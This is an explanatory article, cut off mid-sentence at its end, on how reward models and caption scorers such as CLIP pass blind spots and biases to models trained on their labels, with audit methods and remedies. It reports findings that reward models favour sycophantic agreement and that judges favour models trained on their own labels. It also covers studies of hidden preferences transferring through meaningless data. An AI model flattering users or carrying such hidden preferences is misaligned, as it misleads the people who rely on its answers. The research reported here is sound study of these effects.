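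To see how often real reward models favour agreement, the researchers added a user's mistaken suggestion to factual questions. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the suggestion and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher mean reward for roughly 30% to 40% of prompts.

They then tested best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. As N grew, the selected answers agreed with the user more often on prompts where the gap favoured agreement, and less often on the other prompts. The researchers had measured the gaps on another model's answers, so the gaps predicted behaviour on new text. However, they used the same reward model to measure the gaps and select the answers, so some relationship between the two is unsurprising.

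Selection also doesn't change the model. The evidence from training is that one model was more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before. That fits the theory, but without a copy trained with a reward that didn't favour agreement, we can't tell whether favouring agreement caused the increase.

### Values that come from the base model

A reward model can also have preferences that don't come from its labels. Developers usually build one by further training an existing language model, called the base model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested what ten leading open reward models retain from their base models. Some were built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma.

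They had each reward model score every word or piece of a word in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They compared how the models ranked two groups of words from a psychological dictionary. Agency words concern individual goals, such as "success" and "freedom", and communion words concern relationships, such as "love" and "family". Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based ones ranked communion words higher. The differences were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, a medium effect.

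Christian and colleagues found the same pattern in the probabilities that the underlying Llama and Gemma models gave these words, both before and after those models were trained to follow instructions. To compare the two families over the whole vocabulary, they used the DPO result that the difference between two models can be written as a reward. If $p$ is the probability Gemma gives a word and $q$ the probability Llama gives it, their score is

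$$\tfrac12(p+q)(\ln q-\ln p).$$

Without the first factor, the largest scores could go to words that neither model would ever use, because one tiny probability can still be a thousand times another. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models when the factor was included.

The researchers then trained their own reward models from both base models on the same preference pairs. With 77,000 pairs, the difference between them was largest at the start, shrank during the first third of training, then stayed roughly constant. In runs with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another dataset, removing most of the difference took about 100,000 pairs. Even then, reward models based on a third family, Qwen, differed from the other two. Another group's Llama- and Gemma-based reward models differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs, though that group's method is designed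 to preserve more of the base model.

There is no correct answer to what the greatest thing ever is, so these are differences in values rather than errors. Christian and colleagues expect the highest-scoring words to influence a model trained on the rewards. This is plausible but untested, since the study didn't train one. A curator may not be able to remove a bias by correcting the labels, and two reward models with the same base may share it even if different people labelled their data.

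### Models that suit their own judge

If a judge's preferences pass into the trained model, that judge should later rate the model more highly than other judges do. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured this favouritism. In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answered 30,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a separate copy of a smaller model on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the copies against each other.

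The preference leakage score is the difference between a copy's win rate with its related judge and its average win rate with both judges, as a percentage of that average. If each copy wins 60% of the time with its related judge and 40% with the other, the score is 20%. The score was 23.6% for two copies of Mistral 7B, one trained on answers from GPT-4o and the other on answers from Gemini. For GPT-4o and Llama, it was −0.1%, so the effect doesn't occur with every pair of judges.

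These copies learned from text that the large models had written, which gave them far more to imitate than labels would. In a second experiment, closer to how a curator would use a judge, GPT-4o and Gemini only labelled pairs of answers, and the researchers trained the copies on those labels with DPO. The score fell from 23.6% to 5.2%. If the average win rate is 50%, a score of 23.6% corresponds to win rates of about 62% with the related judge and 38% with the other, and a score of 5.2% to about 53% and 47%.

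Favouritism alone doesn't prove that the copies learned errors, since training on a judge's labels is supposed to make a model fit that judge's preferences. But the preferences were partly superficial. Li, Sun and colleagues tested copies trained on written answers by having another model rewrite their answers in a neutral style before judging. The score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%.

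The result also suggests that, as with Perspective API, a judge used for evaluation may overrate a model trained on that judge's labels.

### Preferences hidden in meaningless data

A judge's preference can pass to a model trained on its choices even when the answers have nothing to do with that preference. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had a neutral copy of Qwen 2.5 7B write five number sequences per prompt. A second copy, given an instruction saying that it loved cats, acted as the judge. Each sequence's score was its log-probability with this instruction minus its log-probability with a neutral one. The highest- and lowest-scoring sequences for each prompt became a preference pair.

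The researchers trained one model on these pairs and another on the same pairs with the labels reversed, then asked both about their favourite animal. On 82% of the questions, the first model was more likely than the second to choose "cat", where 50% would mean no consistent difference. In separate runs, the figure was 96% for lions and 52% for pandas. The reversed labels are a strong control because both models saw exactly the same text.

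Ordinary curation would rarely transmit such a clean signal, because subtracting the neutral score removes everything the judge would normally reward, such as following the instructions. When the judge instead had to state which of two sequences it preferred, the figures were 0%, 12% and 34%. A figure of 0% means that the model with reversed labels was more likely to choose "cat" on every question, so the preference moved the wrong way. A judge trained to prefer the animal gave better but still inconsistent results.

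According to the abstract, the effect grows over repeated rounds of training. The effect grew when the models imitated the preferred sequences, but with DPO it was smaller in the second round for all three animals.

In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) studied the same kind of transfer without subtracting a neutral score. They used group relative policy optimization, a common form of reinforcement learning in which a model writes several outputs per prompt and training favours those that score above the group's average. Two small models (1 and 1.7 billion parameters) wrote invented words or numbers, and a judge with a preferred animal scored these outputs. Each run was paired with one in which the judge preferred a different animal.

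The preference transferred in 18 of the 46 settings that met the study's requirements. The effects were small. The relative probability of the two animal names differed between the two runs by a factor of 1.02 to 1.18, and chance could explain the few changes in the animals that the models actually named. Where Kim and Choi removed only the part of the reward that differed between the judges, the transfer disappeared, so that part was the cause.

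Accidental features of the text carried the effect. Judges gave higher scores to invented words that shared letters with the name of their animal, and naming an animal in the instructions also made a judge favour larger or smaller numbers. Whether these preferences affected the trained model depended on how its own probabilities responded to those features. No setting showed clear transfer with judges from the other model family, or with the 8-billion-parameter judges tested, including those from the trained model's own family.

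Kim and Choi repeated the experiment with judges instructed to value being rude, harsh or persuasive. In six of twelve settings, the model's preference had clearly moved by the end of training, but in two of those six it had moved away from the judge's. The effect on the models' choices between descriptions of themselves was at most about one percentage point.

### Which errors last

Even a preference that is clear in a reward model's scores can weaken considerably in the model trained on them. *Behavioral Canaries* (2026) used planted preference examples to teach a reward model to favour a particular kind of answer when the prompt contained a marked document. The document raised that answer's reward by 0.48 on one dataset and 0.53 on another. After reinforcement learning, the corresponding effect in the trained model was about 0.08 and 0.12, or 17% and 23% of the original.

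That percentage depends on how the model is trained, so it isn't a general rate of inheritance. The sycophancy formula divides the reward gap by $\beta$, so a smaller $\beta$, which keeps the model less close to its starting point, would pass on more of the same preference. Longer training could also pass on more.

The formula also helps explain why formatting passed on so easily. The Llama model already used bold text and lists in many but not all of its answers, so the reward model often had both formatted and plain candidates to choose from. The hidden animal preferences, by contrast, accounted for at most about 4% of the judges' effect on training, and the rest of the reward affected both runs in much the same way.

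CLIP's errors about relations probably fall somewhere in between. They matter only when the candidate captions disagree about a relation, but they can pass between models that aren't closely related, because the caption itself states the false relation. The animal preferences passed by a hidden route that required closely related models. That route seems unlikely for a CLIP scoring model, which shares neither its architecture nor its training with the language model that learns from its labels.

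The evidence on model size is mixed. In the 2023 experiments on weak-to-strong generalization, larger models copied fewer of a weaker teacher's errors than smaller models did. Preference leakage scores were also highest in the smallest models of each family tested. Li, Sun and colleagues suggest that small models may learn little beyond features that recur constantly, such as formatting.

Two other findings suggest the opposite. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* cites earlier studies which found that sycophancy tends to increase with model size. Christian and colleagues found that the gap between "Freedom" and "Love" was generally wider in larger Llama and Gemma models. Developers build scoring models from these models, so a larger scoring model may start with a stronger bias.

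Knowing the right answer may help a larger model resist a teacher's errors, but this doesn't help with preferences about style or values, which have no right answer. The models trained in these experiments were also small by current standards, mostly 1 to 14 billion parameters, and none of the studies repeated its training experiment on a model near today's frontier.

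## How can a curator find the blind spots before training?

Scoring a few thousand captions costs far less than a training run, so a curator can measure a scoring model's accuracy on each type of error before another model learns from its choices. Different studies supply the parts of such an audit, which fit together in this order:

1. List the types of error that would do harm in the trained model.
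2. Plant each type in captions from the real candidate pool, and measure how often the scoring model prefers the true version.
3. Have people judge unaltered pairs from the same pool.
4. Check whether the score follows length, text in the image or topic, and compare acceptance rates across groups.
5. Train one small model on pairs the scoring model picked and another on random pairs, and grade both with an instrument that makes different errors.

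### Choosing and planting the errors

The list of blind spots to check depends on what the trained model is for. A model that checks stock on shelves needs numbers and positions, while one that answers questions also needs negation. The compositionality benchmarks cover most types, but a curator can also search for blind spots that nobody has listed. Tong, Jones and Steinhardt (2023), in *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models*, looked for pairs of sentences that CLIP's text encoder maps to nearly the same vector but a text-only encoder clearly separates. GPT-4 then read 150 such pairs and described the patterns. Across two collections of captions, it found 14, including negation, quantity ("a few books" and "many books") and when something happens. Without the sentence pairs, language models came up with only two of the 14.

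That search covers only the text encoder. On the image side, *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (2026) gives an example in which moving a dog from the centre of a picture to its edge removed "dog" from the concepts that best explained CLIP's image vector. Errors about objects near the edge therefore belong on the list. *From What to How* (2025) searched CLIP's internal features for ones that contributed unexpectedly to high scores for images of the wrong class, and found 78 failures with compound nouns and 76 with ambiguous words.

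Each planted error should change one fact in a caption written by the models that will supply the real candidates, without making the caption longer or less plausible. The error's position should also vary, because a test with every error in the first sentence would overstate accuracy on long answers. *CLIP Is Shortsighted* added up to five copies of "This is a photo." to the start of two-sentence descriptions that were well within CLIP's text limit. CLIP and SigLIP models then got worse at matching the descriptions to images, although the added words didn't change the content.

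The audit also needs edits that keep the caption true. Li and colleagues planted single errors in captions, and every scoring model they tested preferred the original at least 93% of the time. One of these models, which scored a caption by the probability a language model gives it, also preferred the original 91% of the time when the edited version was equally true, so nearly all of its apparent accuracy could come from a preference for unedited text. A small reward head showed almost no such preference, choosing the original over the true edit 51% of the time, but a larger one favored the edit, choosing the original only 29% of the time.

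### How many pairs each error type needs

Suppose the scoring model prefers the true caption in 59 of 100 pairs. The usual 95% interval for an observed share $\hat p$ from $n$ pairs is

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}},$$

which gives about 49% to 69%. A scoring model that flips a coin could produce this result. With 400 pairs and the same observed share, the interval narrows to about 54% to 64%, which excludes a coin flip.

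This formula is slightly too optimistic for small tests. In simulations by Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 cases. If the scoring model gets every pair right, the formula even gives an interval of zero width. They recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval:

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96.$$

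*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also found that the Wilson interval's coverage stayed near 95% with 15 to 100 cases, while the coverage of the t interval, a common alternative, fell to 72% with 15 cases.

The table applies the Wilson interval to CLIP-DPO's test of its scoring model. Ouali and colleagues report at least 59% for both attributes and relations, so the calculation uses 59% for each.

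| Planted error | Pairs | Observed accuracy (%) | 95% interval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object added | 61 | 83 | 72 to 90 |
| Attribute changed | 76 | 59 | 48 to 69 |
| Relation changed | 119 | 59 | 50 to 67 |

The test shows that CLIP does better than guessing on added objects. It doesn't rule out guessing on attributes, and the result for relations is borderline.

The Wilson interval excludes 50% when $n$ is greater than about $0.96/(\hat p-0.5)^2$. This requires about 9 pairs for an observed accuracy of 83%, 119 for 59% and 384 for 55%. A curator should plan for more pairs, because a scoring model whose true accuracy is 59% will score below 59% in about half of all tests. The test needs about 240 pairs of that type to have an 80% chance of distinguishing this model's accuracy from chance.

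These numbers apply only if the pairs are independent. If the curator plants $m$ errors in each image's caption and results within an image have correlation $\rho$, then $n$ pairs count as only $n/(1+(m-1)\rho)$ independent pairs. With four errors per image and a correlation of 0.3, 400 pairs count as about 210, so using more images is better than planting more errors in each.

### Why planted errors are not enough

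The scoring models that passed Li and colleagues' test with planted errors could not reliably pick out accurate captions written by a model. The researchers had a model write 16 captions per photograph and let reward heads trained on planted errors pick one. In four such tests, between 37.6% and 41.4% of the captions picked by the larger head mentioned an object that was not in the photograph, compared with 37.0% to 40.6% for captions picked at random. A perfect selector would have brought the figure below 10%, so the 16 captions nearly always included one without this error.

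The size of the score differences explains how both results can hold. One planted error lowered a caption's score by 0.3 to 1.1 standard deviations of the scores within a pool. That is enough to decide a comparison between two otherwise identical captions, but real candidates also differ in length, wording and the objects they mention, which all affect the score. If scores are normally distributed and an error lowers the score by 0.3 standard deviations, a caption with the error still outscores an unrelated caption without it 42% of the time. At 1.1 standard deviations, it does so 22% of the time.

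People have to judge some real pairs of captions, preferably those the script would form from the highest- and lowest-scoring candidates. They should record which caption is more accurate and what kind of error separates the two. This also shows how often each type of error occurs in the pool, which matters because a blind spot on a rare type reverses few labels.

If several models wrote the candidate captions, the curator should also compare how often people choose each model's captions with how often the scoring model scores them higher. A measure can agree with people on most pairs and still favour the captions of certain models. *CapArena* (2025), which tests automatic measures against human choices between model-written captions, examines agreement and favouritism separately.

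### Finding the word that is wrong

A CLIP score doesn't indicate which part of a caption lowered it. In *Extract Free Dense Misalignment from CLIP* (Nam, Im and colleagues, 2024), the researchers recover some of that information with a measure called F-CLIPScore. CLIP's text encoder combines words using attention weights, which set how much each word contributes at each layer. The method calculates how the CLIP score would change if each weight grew slightly, multiplies this by the weight and averages the results over the last three layers. A negative value $w_j$ means that word $j$ pulls the score down. The method flags words whose value is below a small negative cutoff, and combines them with the ordinary CLIP score $s$:

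$$\text{F-CLIPScore}=(1-s)\sum_{j\,\text{flagged}} w_j.$$

The result is zero if the method flags nothing, and more negative the worse the caption appears to fit.

Nam and colleagues then looked at captions that the two measures ranked very differently. CLIP gave high scores to captions with a few striking words that matched the image, such as "zebra" or "fishnet tights", even when another word was obviously wrong, such as "cookie" where the picture showed a child. Accurate captions made of common words like "man" and "car" got low scores. A curator can test for this by comparing the scores of a plain, accurate caption and one that correctly names something distinctive but gets something else wrong.

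F-CLIPScore is useful for choosing which captions to inspect by hand, but it is much weaker on real errors than on errors inserted deliberately. With a large CLIP model, it located the wrong word in 83.6% of COCO captions with one noun replaced. On captions with errors made by captioning models, it located an error in only 34.8%. In that second set, 34% of the captions were faulty, and its average precision at picking them out was 0.36, about the same as a random order would achieve.

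The measure also inherits CLIP's weaknesses. In a test on generated images, it found 34% of the wrong nouns but only 8% of the wrong numbers. On SugarCrepe, it raised accuracy from 78% to 89% for added objects but lowered it from 65% to 60% for replaced relations. A dataset's relations may still be wrong even if the measure flags none of them.

*Vision-Encoders (Already) Know What They See* (Oh and Hwang, 2025) also uses the name F-CLIPScore, but for an unrelated measure: the average of the CLIP scores of the whole sentence and of each noun in it. This measure raised accuracy at choosing the caption without a false object from 22.6% to 62.2% on COCO images. When Oh and Hwang used it to filter training data, the trained model's accuracy on questions about which objects are present ranged from 50.1% to 55.5%, depending on how strict the filter was, compared with 50.6% without a filter.

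### What else the score follows

Castro, Ignat and Mihalcea (2023) show in *Scalable Performance Analysis for Vision-Language Models* how to look for such influences without new annotation. They took an existing collection in which each sentence comes with one matching and one non-matching image, computed CLIP scores for both, and correlated the scores with properties of the words. It is important to keep the two scores separate because a property that raises only the matching score helps CLIP, while one that raises both can push a wrong caption's score above a threshold.

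Words for food, for instance, raised the score by 0.042 with matching images and by 0.050 with non-matching ones. An offset like this lets more mismatched food captions pass a filter with a fixed cutoff. It does less harm when CLIP ranks captions of one photograph, since they tend to share a topic. Length can also distort the ranking. Six-word sentences with the wrong image often scored as high as three-word sentences with the right one. To test how text inside an image affects the score, the curator can cover the text and compute the score again, as the studies of LAION did.

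A curator has to repeat these checks for every new scoring model. Li and colleagues trained reward heads by the same method on two sizes of one model, and the correlation between score and answer length was −0.57 for the smaller and +0.44 for the larger. A curator who doesn't know which properties to check can compare the preferred answers as a group with the rejected ones. *UNMASK* (2026) automates this comparison. On a public set of preference pairs, it recovered known shortcuts such as length, formatting and apologetic refusals without a list of properties to check.

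Caption quality can differ between groups, so a curator should compare acceptance rates only on pairs that people have judged to match. If about 30% of pairs pass, the curator needs about 1,100 pairs per group to distinguish a gap of 3.8 percentage points from chance. The DataComp audit found a gap of that size between male and female faces.

### The trial run and its grader

The small training run tests whether the blind spots reach a trained model. Both models should start as identical copies and train for the same number of steps on equally many pairs from the same candidates, so that only the selection differs. In Li and colleagues' experiment, where about 40% of captions contained an invented object, selected pairs beat random ones by only 2.2 points. Confirming a difference that small would take about 3,800 captions per model if the two sets of results were independent. Testing both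 models on the same photographs and comparing their captions image by image usually reduces this number.

The grader must not share the scoring model's errors, or it will count an inherited error as a success. This risk is clearest when the same measure supplies both the labels and the grades. Li and colleagues trained another head on labels from CHAIR, which counts mentions of absent objects, and its picks then improved by 5.1 points on CHAIR. They acknowledge that this shows fewer mentions of absent objects, not greater accuracy in general.

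Models can also share blind spots in less visible ways. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) tested language models as judges of other models' answers and found that they overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same provider. A judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same one. A judge of a different design may not help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind of automated judge and found that the language models repeated nearly all of the other judge's confident errors.

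A curator can measure the overlap on pairs that people have labelled. Let $a$ be the share of pairs that the scoring model gets wrong, $b$ the share that the grader gets wrong, and $c$ the share that both get wrong. The correlation between their errors is

$$\phi=\frac{c-ab}{\sqrt{a(1-a)\,b(1-b)}}.$$

Suppose the scoring model errs on 30% of pairs and the grader on 20%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 6% of pairs. If both are wrong on 15%, $\phi$ is 0.49, and the grader approves half of the scoring model's errors instead of a fifth.

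In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) used this measure on nine language models from seven families, which judged whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine votes held about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions. Independent judges would all be wrong on fewer than one, on average. Question difficulty explained little of the correlation, which fell to 0.06 when Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among questions of similar difficulty.

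For an audit, the curator should calculate $\phi$ separately for each type of error, because two models can have mostly unrelated errors and still both fail on relations. If the overlap is large for one type, people have to grade that type. The test images must also not appear in the training data. About a quarter of the questions in one benchmark that Li and colleagues used overlapped with a public preference dataset. Models fine-tuned on that dataset got 80% of those questions right, compared with 60% to 64% for models not trained on it, and their lead disappeared on the remaining questions.

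## What reduces the inheritance, and what does it cost?

After an audit finds a blind spot, a curator can replace the scoring model, combine it with others, or change the data or the training loss. These remedies can prevent wrong labels, missing examples or both, but they don't change the trained model's own image encoder. Developers have to do that separately, as in the experiment that gave LLaVA a second encoder. Narrower repairs include retraining encoders on foils, covering the text in an image before scoring it, and discarding long captions.

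### Scoring models that answer a question

CLIP encodes the image and the caption separately, so neither can affect how the network reads the other. Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, gave both to a single question-answering model and used its probability of answering "Yes" as the score:

$$\text{VQAScore}=P(\text{Yes}\mid\text{image, "Does this figure show [caption]?"}).$$

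This reduces wrong labels about attributes and relations. On Winoground, VQAScore chose the right caption for both photographs in 60.0% of sets, compared with 27.8% for CLIP ViT-L/14. Its group score was 46.0%, compared with CLIP's 7.8%. On the simpler sets that involve spatial relations, the group scores were 57.3% for VQAScore and 8.5% for CLIP. Newer generative models probably do better.

Other methods split a caption into small questions and count the right answers, so they can detect only errors the questions cover. One of them, B-VQA, asks only about objects and their attributes (*CARINOX*, 2025), so a false relation may not lower its score. The model answering the questions can also be biased. LLaVA-1.5 answered "Yes" to 80% of the Winoground questions whose correct answer was "No". A method that counts such a model's answers will often give a true and a false caption the same score,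 whereas VQAScore can still separate them if the model gives "Yes" a slightly lower probability for the false one.

The best version of VQAScore contains CLIP's image encoder, so it can still miss differences that the encoder doesn't register. It also needs far more computation. *BEiTScore* (Gomes, Martins and Zerva, 2026) compares it with newer alternatives, including the paper's own model, also called BEiTScore, which is a smaller network that likewise reads image and caption together. The table shows agreement with human ratings in two collections. A score of 100 would mean the same order as people, and 0 would mean no relation. The times assume five million image-caption pairs and a processor that performs 100 trillion operations per second.

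| Scoring model | Billion operations per pair | Time for 5 million pairs | Agreement, Flickr8K-Expert | Agreement, Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B | 7 | 6 minutes | 52.3 | 51.8 |
| CLIP ViT-L | 84 | 1.2 hours | 54.7 | 55.4 |
| BEiTScore, small | 84 | 1.2 hours | 59.4 | 58.9 |
| BEiTScore, large | 297 | 4.1 hours | 60.2 | 59.5 |
| VQAScore | 3,742 | 52 hours | 41.0 | 53.4 |
| EXPERT, a language model tuned to grade captions | 9,317 | 129 hours | 56.7 | 61.8 |

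Two days on one processor is a modest amount of compute for a preference dataset, but VQAScore would take about 133,000 processor-hours to score the 12.8 billion pairs in CommonPool, compared with about 260 for the small CLIP model. CLIP can also reuse an image's vector for every caption, so the real difference is larger.

VQAScore agrees with people less well than CLIP ViT-L does in both collections, although it does much better on Winoground. This is probably because human ratings of short captions mostly reflect whether the caption fits the image overall. Gomes and colleagues trained BEiTScore to reject captions with planted errors before fine-tuning it on human ratings, and found that the first stage hardly changed its agreement with people. A curator should therefore choose a scoring model by its accuracy on the relevant types of error rather than its agreement with general ratings.

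BEiTScore's training data also included captions with repeated or shuffled words, the fault that the CLIP reward encouraged. A language model wrote many of the other wrong captions in that data, so BEiTScore may have learned to recognize that model's style of error. The audit's edits that keep a caption true would help detect this.

### Does a larger encoder help?

A larger contrastive encoder keeps CLIP's main advantage, its low compute requirement, but increasing size does not reliably reduce blind spots. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 encoders with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters. One of their tests, UrbanCars, measures how well an encoder distinguishes city cars from country cars when the background and a nearby object may suggest the wrong answer, as with a pickup truck on a city street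 beside a traffic light. The test reports the encoder's lowest accuracy across eight groups of images.

Across the 194 encoders, size had a rank correlation of 0.68 with ImageNet accuracy but 0.05 with worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars. In 26 comparisons where only the size differed, the larger encoder was on average 2.6 points better on ImageNet and 4.2 points worse on UrbanCars. The UrbanCars changes were inconsistent, with 12 gains and 13 losses. In one SigLIP 2 series, worst-group accuracy fell from 82.4% to 34.4% at the next size up, then rose to 50.4%.

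Larger encoders did better mainly when the background and the nearby object both matched the car. The correlation between encoder size and performance was 0.52 for these images and 0.16 for images where both were misleading, which suggests that larger encoders use context more.

The amount of training data was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.41 on UrbanCars. Sarridis and colleagues also credit careful data selection. Encoders trained on a selected collection, DFNDR-2B, had an average worst-group accuracy of 78.7%, compared with 54.1% for encoders trained on a similar amount of unfiltered web data. They attribute the whole gap to selection, but the encoders trained on the two collections came from different families. In the same results, encoders trained on the filtered DataComp-1B averaged 62.0%, the same as those trained on the unfiltered CommonPool-1B.

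More data of the same kind doesn't fix every bias either. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025) found that training on 100 billion examples instead of 10 billion did not weaken a SigLIP model's association between gender and occupation. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) attributes several weaknesses in reasoning to reporting bias, people's tendency to leave the obvious out of captions. It proposes instructing annotators to include this information, but the researchers lacked the resources to produce training data this way at scale.

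These are mostly classification tests, so they don't measure how well an encoder ranks captions. SigLIP-L/16 scored only 36.8% or 56.8% on UrbanCars, depending on image resolution, yet it ranked second among the scoring models in the CLIP-DPO comparison.

### Learning from checked errors

Reward heads trained on planted errors were poor at choosing among a model's real captions, so Li and colleagues trained a head on the model's own mistakes. The model wrote 16 answers per prompt, and a simple program, the verifier, marked each one right or wrong. It compared answers to questions with the known answers, and used CHAIR to check captions for objects that were not in the photograph. Pairing right answers with wrong ones produced 3,462 pairs, 1,038 of them captions.

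This remedy replaces the scoring model's predictions with checked labels. When the new head picked one caption out of 16, the share of captions with an invented object was 5.1 percentage points lower than for the model's default captions (95% interval 3.1 to 7.1). A head trained without any pairs from one of the two captioning sets still lowered the share on that set by 4.1 points.

The new head selected better captions but did worse as a general judge, so a curator who chose by benchmark score would have rejected it. Its accuracy on VL-RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, was 61.5%, compared with 67.9% for the head trained on planted errors. On the benchmark's hallucination questions, the new head scored 68.8% and the other head scored 76.9%.

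The verifier has its own blind spot, because CHAIR recognizes only the 80 kinds of object annotated in COCO. Two captions that name the same dog and skateboard get the same score, even if only one is right about whether the dog is riding. On relations, its labels should therefore be right only about half the time, which weakens the training signal without reversing it. A vague caption that names few objects is also unlikely to fail the check. Because CHAIR also supplied the grades, the 5.1 points would not reveal a loss of detail.

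The gain in selection also didn't clearly carry over to a trained model. After DPO on the checked pairs, 41.4% of the model's captions contained an invented object, compared with 41.2% after DPO on random pairs. Invented objects made up a smaller share of all objects mentioned, 7.3% instead of 8.2%, but there were more checked pairs than random ones.

For generated images, an object detector can check more of what CLIP misses, including the number, colour and position of objects. A head trained on 3,000 pairs labelled by the detector picked images that passed the detector's test 5.4 points more often than random picks did, while images picked by CLIP score passed 3.0 points more often than random picks. Here too, the detector both supplied the labels and graded the result.

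### When a vote helps

Suppose three scoring models are each right on 70% of pairs and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, all three are right on 0.7³ = 34.3% of pairs and exactly two are right on 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 44.1%, so the vote is right on 78.4%. If the three always make the same errors, the vote is right on 70%.

Real scoring models usually fall in between. In a simple model, they all give the same answer with probability $\phi$ and otherwise err independently. The correlation between any two models' errors is then $\phi$, and the vote's accuracy is

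$$0.784-0.084\,\phi.$$

Kohli found an average correlation of 0.39 among nine language-model judges. At that correlation, the vote is right on 75.1% of pairs, so tripling the scoring work raises accuracy by about five percentage points.

A vote makes a blind spot worse if the scoring models share it. If three models each get 40% of relation pairs right and their errors are independent, their majority vote gets only 35.2% right. Adding weak models to a good one can also lower accuracy. If one model gets 85% of pairs right and two others get 59%, an equal vote gets 76% right when their errors are independent, so the curator should use the best model alone.

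Requiring all three models to agree can raise accuracy, but it discards many examples. With three independent models that are each 70% accurate, the agreed labels are 93% correct, but only 37% of pairs remain. But on the relation pairs, where each model is 40% accurate, the models agree on 28% of pairs and only 23% of those labels are correct.

Agarwal, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Image-Text Metrics Respect Semantic Invariances?*, give direct evidence that image-text scoring models share errors. They changed images in ways that should not affect whether a caption fits, then scored them with five methods, including the CLIP score and a language-model judge. Turning an image upside down raised all five scores by about 6% to 8%. Moving the main object from the top left to the bottom right raised them by about 7% to 9%. Three annotators compared the original and changed versions of 480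 such items, some of which had a changed caption instead of a changed image. In 96.6% of cases, a majority judged the two versions equally good.

Averaging the five scores would not remove these shifts. They matter most for a filter with a fixed cutoff, because a change to the image tends to affect the scores of all its captions. Changing the wording can also affect how captions rank, and adding adjectives such as "cheap" or "American" shifted the scores. Most of the tests used photographs with one main object and captions such as "There is a bed", so the shifts may differ for ordinary captions.

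Agarwal and colleagues also propose a correction. It measures how far a pair's score moves under each family of edits, then subtracts a multiple of that movement from the score. This roughly halved the sensitivity to the edits, but it requires scoring many altered versions of each pair. It covers only the edits on the curator's list, and it lowers any unstable score, even one that was already too low. The researchers set the correction's strength so that the scores stayed closely correlated with those of two other methods, both of which had shown the same shifts.

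Votes work best when the scoring models have different weaknesses, as CLIP scores and LLaVA-1.5's own probabilities seem to have had.

### Keeping some of what the filter rejects

If a filter removes too many examples of one kind, the simplest remedy is to put some of them back. Nicolicioiu, Ghotra and colleagues did this in *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (2026), where they trained a CLIP model from scratch on 11.49 million image-text pairs. After each of eight rounds, the model itself scored all the pairs. The highest-scoring 30% or 40% counted twice in the next round, and the rest stayed in the data with their normal weight.

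Mixing limits how much a blind spot can remove. If the scoring model rejects every caption about relations, an ordinary filter leaves none. Mixing keeps the full dataset and counts the top 30% twice, so the total weight rises from 1 to 1.3 and the share of relation captions falls only to 1/1.3 = 77% of what it was. The model can also select a caption that scored badly in an early round once it has learned more. Without mixing, a model that keeps choosing its own data can narrow it to examples that are already easy for it.

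| Training data | Image and text retrieval (%) | Average over 38 tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 14.1 | 19.0 |
| Top 30% by OpenAI's CLIP | 10.2 | 17.3 |
| Top 30% by OpenAI's CLIP, plus all pairs | 14.4 | 19.6 |
| Self-filtering, top 30% counted twice | 14.5 | 19.2 |
| Self-filtering, top 40% counted twice | 14.2 | 19.5 |

Mixing clearly beat training only on the filtered pairs. Its advantage over using all pairs is uncertain, because the averages varied by about one point between repeated runs. The comparison also leaves out the compute used to score the data. Nicolicioiu and colleagues did not test compositionality, so the results don't show whether mixing preserved any particular skill.

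Mixing also keeps mismatched captions in the data. For preference data, the discarded pairs would need labels from another source. CLIP-DPO discarded pairs with nearly equal scores, so CLIP's own labels for them would be close to random.

### Loss functions that discount doubtful labels

Noise-aware preference optimization changes how strongly the model learns from a pair whose label looks doubtful. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Multimodal Large Language Models via Noise-Aware Preference Optimization*, replaced the DPO loss with

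$$L_k(m)=\frac{1-\sigma(m)^k}{k},$$

where $m$ is the reward of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one. As $k$ approaches 0, this becomes the ordinary DPO loss. With a larger $k$, the push from each pair shrinks by the factor $\sigma(m)^k$. When $k=0.5$, a pair to whose labelled order the model gives a probability of 0.9 keeps 95% of its influence, while a pair at 0.1 keeps 32%.

The researchers used the method on labels that were wrong by accident. They had LLaVA-1.5 answer questions without seeing the image, or describe the image without seeing the question, and marked all these answers as rejected, though some were correct. On a hallucination benchmark, 25.7% of responses from the model trained with the new loss mentioned an invented object, compared with 29.0% with ordinary DPO on the same data.

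It is a poor remedy for a scoring model that is usually wrong about some type of pair. If a share $q$ of the labels is correct and $k$ is below 1, the best reward gap is

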